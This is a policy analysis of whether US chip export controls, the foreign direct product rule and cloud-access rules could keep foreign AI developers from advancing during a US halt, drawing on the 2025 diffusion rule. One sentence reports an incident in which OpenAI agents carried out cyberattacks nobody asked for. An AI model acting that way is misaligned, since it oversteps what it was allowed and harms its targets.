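# Chip export controls and cloud access rules as means of extending a US halt on AI development abroad

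## Why a halt at home raises the question of compute abroad

Export controls forbid firms to send certain goods abroad without their government's permission. The United States has applied them to chipmaking equipment bound for China since 2019 and to advanced AI chips since 2022, and it tightened them in each of the next three years, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025). The aim was to keep rivals, above all China, behind in AI while American companies advanced. In 2026 another possible use emerged. If the United States slowed or stopped its own AI developers, the same controls, together with rules on renting chips through cloud providers, might keep developers in other countries from continuing.

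A domestic halt is a legal requirement to stop or limit improving frontier AI models (the most capable ones at a given time), and it binds only developers under one country's law. Congress could order OpenAI in San Francisco to stop training, but not Moonshot AI in Beijing, which is close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 on an index of benchmark results, while the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

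The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, because Raschka counts until the next release. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons cover only published models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that a lead on benchmarks need not be a lead in factories, drones or cyber defence. Still, if Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, a six-month US halt with no other measures would probably end with a Chinese model ahead.

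### The proposals of 2026

Until the summer of 2026 this was mostly hypothetical. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately slowing frontier progress, up to and including a full pause. The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asks for the means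 to slow down but does not yet ask anyone to do so.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which models improve. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

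- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making models do what their developers intend). But, as Bauschard recounts, he also said that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Public benchmarks show a lead of three or four months, so a slowdown of a year or two would require either an agreement with China or a means of holding Chinese developers back.

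By November, Amodei (2026) had made the connection to chips explicit, restating the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the best-known advocate of pacing does not advocate a halt. He wants Congress to pass a law built on five principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in turn in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

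The most concrete designs for a legal limit come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options, in rising order of difficulty:

- **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
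- **Fixed shares of computing power**, for example at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company must publish. That would leave 5% for everything else.
- **A cap on the AI that does AI research.** Companies could use a model for research only if its training had ended some months before, perhaps nine.
- **A ceiling on risk**, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

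All four are domestic halts in the sense given above, though only the pause stops progress outright. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already impose pacing with almost no preparation. They would begin at home and extend it internationally later, so for an unknown period only American developers would be restricted. They expect China to slow somewhat even during that period, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (train their own models on).

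The idea had little support in Washington that autumn. Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump had indicated he was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. By November, however, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. House Speaker Mike Johnson urged Congress to resist an emergency moratorium (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that under a moratorium the country would lose its "edge to China", which would endanger national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made much the same complaint against Amodei.

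The objection assumes that Chinese developers could keep advancing fast enough to matter while American developers stopped. That depends a good deal on their supply of computing power.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They count a total in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and a chip's speed in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, therefore deliver

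10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer with half the chips can do the same total amount of computation by running them for twice as long, though if the run takes too long, the result will be out of date when it finishes. This is one reason a chip shortage tends to delay a project before stopping it.

Training is the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's weights; inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. A pause that makes companies use all their compute to serve outside customers is in effect an "inference only" rule. Such a rule is easier to write into law than to apply in a data centre, because much the same chips do both jobs. The distinction also means less now that models do AI research, since running a thousand copies of a model on experiments counts as inference but does the work of a research staff. A foreign developer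 with chips nominally set aside for customers can use them for training or for this kind of research.

An AI project also needs researchers, data and good algorithms, but chips are easier to control. Researchers can emigrate, data can be copied in an afternoon, and an algorithm may be simple enough to explain in a conversation. Chips are physical objects that a customs officer can count, and only a handful of firms can make the best ones. They are also hard to hide in bulk. The ten thousand H100s in the example would draw more than ten megawatts with their cooling. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic has likewise described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. The argument that chips are easier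 to control than ideas hardly depends on Anthropic's claims, but its view of how large the effect would be deserves less weight because it competes with Chinese developers and gains if they run short of chips.

### Where the United States has a hold

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. American firms dominate design, above all Nvidia, followed by AMD, Google and others, and their design software comes largely from two more American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, the making of the circuits on silicon wafers. It depends on lithography machines, which project the circuit patterns onto the wafer with light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are among the main suppliers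 of the equipment that fabrication plants use to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor with data, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. The United States therefore has direct control over design, design software and some of the equipment. Its control over Taiwanese fabrication, Korean memory and Dutch lithography is indirect, and depends on rules that cover foreign goods made with American technology and on the cooperation of the governments concerned.

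China is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home. According to The Decoder, an analysis that Anthropic cited put the computing power of Huawei, a leading Chinese AI chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The American government's main tool along this chain is the export licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list the goods, destinations and uses for which an exporter needs permission, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. A licence typically covers a stated item going to a stated recipient, and BIS can attach conditions. The same licence requirement can let through many chips or none, depending on how BIS treats the applications, so the government has some room to tighten controls quickly.

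A developer can use chips without owning them by renting them over a network from a cloud provider, which export lawyers call remote access. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Malaysia can train a model on chips that never enter China. Export licences were developed to control the movement of goods, so renting needs its own rules, including rules on how providers verify who their customers really are.

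### A nine-to-one advantage and a three-month lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. Yet the gap between the two countries' models is a few months rather than several years, which is hard to explain if compute matters as much as supporters of compute restrictions believe.

Chinese labs stay close partly because American compute is divided among several rival companies. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research also speeds up less than in proportion to compute, and Parrack guesses that a 3.5-fold edge makes it about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's account, as summarised by The Decoder, is that Chinese labs keep up by using smuggled chips, renting foreign data centres and copying American models. If that is right, the small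 gap is better evidence that the controls have been porous than that compute matters little. This reading calls for caution, because a believer in export controls would also offer it if the controls had failed for some other reason.

Parrack is optimistic about pacing, by which he means running research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs use for it, while they go on deploying AI. He argues from the nine-to-one figure that American labs could match or double the compute China uses for research and still have most of their own left for safety, security and ordinary business. He counts the failure of export controls among the objections he has to answer. A strict pause changes the argument, because extra chips don't speed up research at a lab that may not do any. The research race then depends on the absolute amount of compute left in foreign hands, rather than on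 the ratio between American and Chinese compute that controls have to preserve under pacing.

### Whose development is at stake

Most of the debate is about China, for good reason. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers near the top of the open-weight rankings. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu also train large models.

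But a US halt would leave developers in friendly countries just as free to continue. Mistral AI works in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and LG in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of them has the top open or closed model in Raschka's comparison. However, they have had far easier access to American chips than Chinese firms, and a halt would give US investors and researchers a reason to consider funding or joining them. Google DeepMind is a harder case because it has its headquarters in London but an American parent, so its position would depend on whether the law covered foreign subsidiaries.

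No one can take back weights that a developer has already published. A developer abroad could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, or from an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, and would need compute only to improve it.

### What would count as success

People who argue about whether controls "work" often have different outcomes in mind, and three of them matter for a halt.

*Stopping foreign development* means that no developer outside the United States gets enough compute to move past the level at which American developers stopped. This is the hardest standard to meet, because a single well-supplied project anywhere, whether in Abu Dhabi or Beijing, means it has not been met. It gets harder over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result.

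*Delaying* it means slowing foreign developers, with success measured in months gained. Suppose Chinese developers would need three months at their present pace to draw level with a halted American frontier. A control that halved their pace would turn three months into six. It would have to cut their pace to a quarter to extend the delay to a year, the low end of what Amodei hoped for. Parrack estimated that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed, which means speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On that relation, a quarter of the pace means a sixteenth of the compute. He offered the estimate for two labs of equal capability, and stretching it this far is speculative, but it suggests that controls would have to cut compute deeply to gain much time.

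*Gaining leverage for a mutual halt* requires the controls to make an agreement worth more to China than going on alone. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to secure a mutual deal. Beijing at first dismissed the calls for pacing, though Leicht and Singer doubt that this is its permanent position. Even Johnson, who rejected any transnational agency for AI, thought that the American and Chinese presidents needed to "make commitments to one another".

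A control can fail one of these standards and meet another. One that leaks too much to stop anybody may still delay a Chinese developer by half a year, and one that has caused no delay so far may be worth a concession if the threat to tighten it is believable. The standards can also conflict, because stopping foreign development requires controls that stay in place whatever Beijing does, while a bargain requires an American government willing to lift them.

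## How US law reaches chips made and used in other countries

The US government's leverage over foreign AI developers comes from its power to regulate the chips they need, including chips made in Taiwan and sold by one foreign company to another. A halt's potential effect abroad depends on how far that power extends and which buyers current rules don't restrict.

### From the statute to a licence

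US authority over chips abroad comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). The Act requires the President to control exports of items from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. These controls apply whether an American or a foreigner is responsible. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology, so rented computing time is not one.

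BIS implements the Act through the EAR. To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter first classifies the item. Entry 3A090 on the control list covers advanced chips, with the most powerful in paragraph .a, a weaker tier in .b and high-bandwidth memory in .c. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. In October 2023, BIS also added paragraphs ending in .z to nine entries to cover other products containing chips of this class (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

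Whether advanced chips need a licence also depends on their destination. They need one for countries in Group D:1 (national security concerns), Group D:4 (missile technology) and Group D:5 (arms embargoes), except for some close partners, such as Israel, that are also on a friendlier list. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the sale.

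A sale to an unrestricted country may still need a licence because of who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat, and a separate test covers companies with Chinese headquarters. The intended use can also trigger a requirement. For example, the October 2022 rule restricted items for Chinese supercomputers. According to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, the rule defined these as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power (10^17 operations per second) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. About 1,500 H100 chips provide that much computing power. The definition applies whether the owner uses the machine to train a language model or to forecast the weather.

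If an export needs a licence, BIS decides on the application together with other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the presumption BIS starts with. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why it should make an exception. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless there is a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations that needed a licence and a presumption of denial for China and for Chinese companies elsewhere. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it moved certain chips for China to case-by-case review.

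An application to export AI chips must state their total processing power and include a purchase order, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The government therefore knows how much compute is in each sale it approves, but it has no such count for sales that don't need a licence.

The rules also include licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for sales that meet set conditions. One of them, Notified Advanced Computing, lets a seller ship some less powerful chips to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A companion exception for countries in groups D:1 and D:4 requires no notice, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

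### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation.

If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest TPP counts. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. At 16 bits it performs about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives almost the same figure. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from getting under the limit by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. The calculation ignores the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

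A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800. A limit on TPP alone would have an obvious weakness, since a company could buy many small chips, each below the limit, and connect them. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also in 3A090.a if its performance density is 5.92 or more. The weaker tier, 3A090.b, covers two overlapping ranges:

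- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Four Nvidia chips show how the limits work:

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
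| L4 | 242 × 8 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, because of its density |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |

The L4 has an eighth of the H100's computing power and is in the top tier only because of its performance density. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, with a TPP 32 points under the 2,400 limit. The H20 is poor for training, but it reads from its memory faster than the H100 does, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering questions. TPP measures only arithmetic, so it doesn't reflect this memory speed, which would be useful to a developer that had its models do research during a halt.

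### One chip from California to Abu Dhabi

Suppose Nvidia's engineers design an H100 in Santa Clara, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese firm puts it in a server and sells it to a company in Abu Dhabi. The finished chip never enters the United States, but the EAR still covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which has a separate version for advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out three conditions.

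The first condition concerns how the chip was made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as something produced immediately by the use of a technology or piece of software. The H100 qualifies if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is under US control, such as certain chip-design programs. It also qualifies if a "major component" of the plant that made it is the direct product of listed American technology. A major component can be any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, wherever it was built. TSMC's plants use American equipment, so the second test covers nearly anything they make.

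The chip must also be of a listed type, and the H100 qualifies because its TPP is 15,832. Someone in the transaction must also have "knowledge" of a listed destination or buyer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. Abu Dhabi is in a D:4 country, so the Taiwanese firm needs US permission to sell a Taiwanese-made chip to a customer there. It has good reason to apply, because BIS can issue orders that cut it off from American goods.

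In 2024, this rule would not have covered the same chip if the buyer had been Mistral in Paris, because France was not a listed destination. The AI diffusion rule extended that coverage worldwide in January 2025. BIS has since rescinded most of the diffusion rule but kept that extension, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 that goes from Taiwan to Paris is therefore already under US jurisdiction, though the seller needs no licence. To restrict such sales in a halt, BIS would have to add a licence requirement but would not have to claim new authority over foreign-made chips.

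BIS built up this reach in three main steps. In October 2022 it created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and wrote two new foreign direct product rules aimed at China, one for advanced computing items and one for supercomputers. It also extended an older rule covering certain companies on the Entity List. The first version of 3A090 applied only to chips that had both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and much the same processing power.

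The October 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to the D:1 and D:4 countries and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, since both offered ways around a rule that applied only to China.

In the third step, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved further up the supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) placed controls on high-bandwidth memory and added direct product rules for foreign-made chipmaking equipment. These rules cover some machines just because they contain a chip that nobody could have produced without American technology.

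### The headquarters test

A Chinese company can easily avoid a rule based only on destination by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia and buying chips there. Since 17 November 2023, the US has therefore required a licence to supply chips to any buyer that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer itself is located. Under this test, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts as a Chinese buyer.

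The AI diffusion rule accidentally made the test uncertain by moving it, for the most powerful chips, into the same section of the EAR as the new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, some exporters were unsure whether the older test had gone too. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had applied throughout.

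By then Chinese companies had bought many chips through foreign subsidiaries, though it is unclear how many. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a *South China Morning Post* report in which one source put the number of servers at probably hundreds of thousands, but the article's own headline gives hundreds of thousands of chips. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so the two figures differ by a factor of about eight, and both come from one unnamed person. Even the lower figure would be much larger than the ten thousand H100s in the training example above.

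BIS's guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to keep using and servicing these chips "until further notice". A licence requirement applies when chips are transferred or put to a new use, so it has little effect on chips that are already running.

The test also depends on corporate form. A Chinese start-up that really moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent company in China would pass, even if its founders and engineers stayed the same. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners can buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers without counting as a Chinese buyer.

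### The first day of a halt

The government could tighten controls on sales to China on the day a halt began, without issuing a new rule. Under the Act it can suspend or revoke existing licences, and BIS can stop approving applications. BIS can also notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. In August 2022 the government used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China with immediate effect, weeks before the October rule. It did the same with the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia and AMD sell most of the advanced chips that companies outside China can buy on the open market, so a few letters would cover much of the supply.

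New rules take longer, but not much longer once they are written. BIS announced two new direct product rules against Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The October 2022 chip rule came out on 7 October and was fully in force by 21 October. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before its official publication, although exporters had until the end of the month to comply with most of it. BIS can act this quickly because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

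These intervals leave out the months of drafting and the time it takes the government to agree. The Commerce Secretary must consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the White House may take over the process. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A president who wanted controls to take effect at the same time as a halt would need to have them drafted beforehand.

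Preparing early would also limit stockpiling. When companies complained that the October 2022 rule had given them too little notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Congress could hardly pass a halt in secret, and foreign developers could order chips for as long as it debated the bill. The controls would therefore have to come before the halt, perhaps when the bill was introduced.

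BIS would also need a purpose that the Act recognises, and it has one for China. The Act allows controls on items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. Since 2022, BIS has justified its chip rules largely by citing China's military modernisation. That argument would hold just as well during a halt, since a Chinese model would be no less useful to the Chinese army if American developers stopped.

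The military argument for controls is weak for France or South Korea, because both are allies. A better basis would be the power under the Export Control Reform Act to restrict exports where necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". If preventing anyone from building more capable AI became a declared aim of American foreign policy, controls on allies could serve it. An international agreement would be a stronger basis still, because the Act also covers the country's declared international obligations. The Act also lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a concern, which would apply if the government feared that new models would help people make biological weapons. The danger that an AI system might escape human control fits the Act less well. For instance, its language on critical infrastructure refers to activities undertaken "specifically to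 cause" disruption, which would not include an accident.

The strongest legal objection rests on another objective in the same list, preserving American leadership in science and technology. The Act requires the government to use its powers only to further all the listed objectives together. An opponent could argue that stopping the country's own AI developers and then cutting Nvidia off from friendly customers weakens that leadership. The government could reply that the clause concerns the effects of the export controls, not those of the halt, and that keeping others from overtaking a halted industry protects its lead. That reply is reasonable for controls on exports to China but less convincing for exports to Canada. A judge might never hear the objection, because the Act also rules out most of the ordinary grounds on which a company could sue. If Congress imposed the halt itself, it could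 settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act in the same bill.

### Buyers who need no licence

Without such a step, Mistral, Cohere, Naver and LG could keep buying any chip Nvidia would sell them during a halt. They might even find it easier, because American companies that could no longer train new models would probably order fewer chips. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi would need a licence, but BIS's 2023 policy was to presume approval for such a buyer. This would matter little to a government that only wanted to delay China, but it would be a serious problem for one that wanted to stop all foreign development.

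A halt has to restrict what chip buyers do, but the controls mostly depend on who the buyers are and where they are. A French hospital and a French AI company, for example, can buy the same H100 on the same terms. BIS has several ways to narrow this gap, each with a drawback.

One option is to extend the licence requirement to more countries, which the November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary do after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This would be quick. However, BIS described the five countries it has named so far as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the US would be objecting to France training its own models, not to it passing chips to China.

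Another option is to put particular developers on the Entity List, as the government did with Huawei. This is a severe measure because, for some listed companies, the direct product rule covers any foreign-made item that meets its technology test, whatever its TPP. But the Act reserves the list for foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy in specific ways, such as weapons proliferation, terrorism or hostile military programmes. Such a finding against Mistral would be hard to defend and would anger the French government, whose help the United States would need.

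The closest fit to a halt would be an end-use control that requires a licence for chips a buyer will use to train a model above a certain size. BIS has taken steps towards this. In May 2025 it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese company would use their chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. The November 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so BIS already treats some computations differently from others. Because a change of end use within a country counts as a transfer, such a control could in principle apply to a company that bought its chips to serve customers and later began training with them.

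Nvidia knows who its customers are and where the servers go, but it cannot tell from an order what they will compute a year later. A developer in Lyon could buy chips for customer service and then start a training run without telling anyone, and BIS would have no obvious way of noticing. If exports to every country required a licence, the government would not need to know in advance what the chips were for, because it could limit how many each country received. BIS issued a rule of this kind in January 2025.

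## The 2025 AI diffusion rule: a worldwide licence system and its rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to supply chips in 3A090.a, the most powerful tier, to any buyer in any foreign country, but eased that requirement to varying degrees by country. It also added model weights to the control list. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It is still the obvious starting point for anyone designing controls to accompany a halt, because no other US measure has set a numerical limit on the computing power that friendly countries could buy.

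Earlier chip controls were based on the worry that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile army. The diffusion rule also addressed the worry that someone could train a frontier model on a large enough cluster almost anywhere, and that somebody might then steal or misuse the model. BIS therefore left small purchases nearly unrestricted and focused its controls on large ones.

### Three groups of countries

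The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could buy chips in any of these countries without a licence if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in the group. It first had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the new weight control. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

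BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China. The remaining countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle group between these and the favoured group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, while others, such as Poland and Portugal, were in the middle one.

Under an exception for small orders, a buyer in the middle group could buy up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, as long as it didn't buy through a distributor. To sell it more, the seller could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the whole country reached 790 million TPP, a cap covering 2025 through 2027, and would refuse applications after that. It could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if the government gave suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

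The largest allowances went to data-centre operators that agreed to security conditions and passed an interagency review. BIS called these operators National Validated End Users. Each had a separate cap for each country where it operated. These caps rose over time and did not count against the national cap.

Companies from the favoured group could apply for a broader approval that let them build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. They could put at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the favoured group, and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 across the middle group, with no more than 70,000 of them in India.

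### How large a cluster the caps allowed

The table converts the main caps into H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each. The last column gives the number of operations a cluster of that size could complete in 100 days at 40% of its top speed, as in the earlier example of ten thousand H100s.

| Cap | Million TPP | H100s | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
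| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| One country, with full increase for assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Approved operator in one country, late 2026 | 4,273 | 269,900 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

Because the caps were in TPP, a buyer who chose a chip twice as powerful as the H100 could have only half as many.

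Under the rule's small-order exception, a developer in Warsaw could have bought up to 1,700 H100s in 2025 and another 1,700 in 2026. Those 3,400 chips would take more than two years to complete 10^26 operations, the level at which the rule's control on model weights began. With ordinary licences, the developer could have owned up to about 50,000 chips by the end of 2026, if no other Polish buyer had used any of the national cap. As an approved operator, it could have owned up to about 270,000, which would complete 10^26 operations in 11 days.

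Poland's total could therefore have exceeded the national cap. Several operators could win approval there, each with an allowance more than five times the cap by the end of 2026. The size of the Warsaw cluster would have depended mainly on whether BIS approved the developer, and the review gave officials broad discretion to refuse.

BIS set the operators' caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. For example, xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in September 2024, and an approved operator's cap was scheduled to reach that figure in the last quarter of 2025. The intended delay depended on American clusters continuing to grow.

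BIS planned to count shipments against the caps from 13 January 2025, although sellers did not have to comply until 15 May. This smaller feature of the rule would be useful in a halt, because a middle-group country that bought heavily in those four months would have used up its own allowance.

### The control on model weights

The new control-list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A training run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for a model's capability, and accepted that better measures might be developed.

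BIS wrote another foreign direct product rule to cover models trained abroad. It treated a data centre as a plant and its chips as major components, so if the chips were subject to US controls, the weights made with them were too. If Mistral had trained a closed model above the threshold on H100s in France, the weights would have come under US law. Mistral could have sent them to a Japanese company without a licence, under certain security conditions. It would have needed a licence to send them to an Indian company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Indian customers could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on such access.

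The rule did not prohibit training. It controlled transfers of finished weights but exempted published ones, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model. The threshold also rose with the best open-weight model, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open-weight one. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could also add at least 2 × 10^25 operations of further training to an open-weight model without bringing the result under control. Ten thousand H100s would take about 58 days to do that much training.

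BIS used the same entry to influence cloud providers. It warned them that if they helped a company from outside the favoured group train a model above the threshold, they might be aiding an unlicensed export when the customer took the weights to its home country. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* says this in effect restricted the sale of some cloud services to Chinese AI developers, and concludes that BIS seemed to have reopened the gap when it abandoned the rule.

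### The argument over the rule

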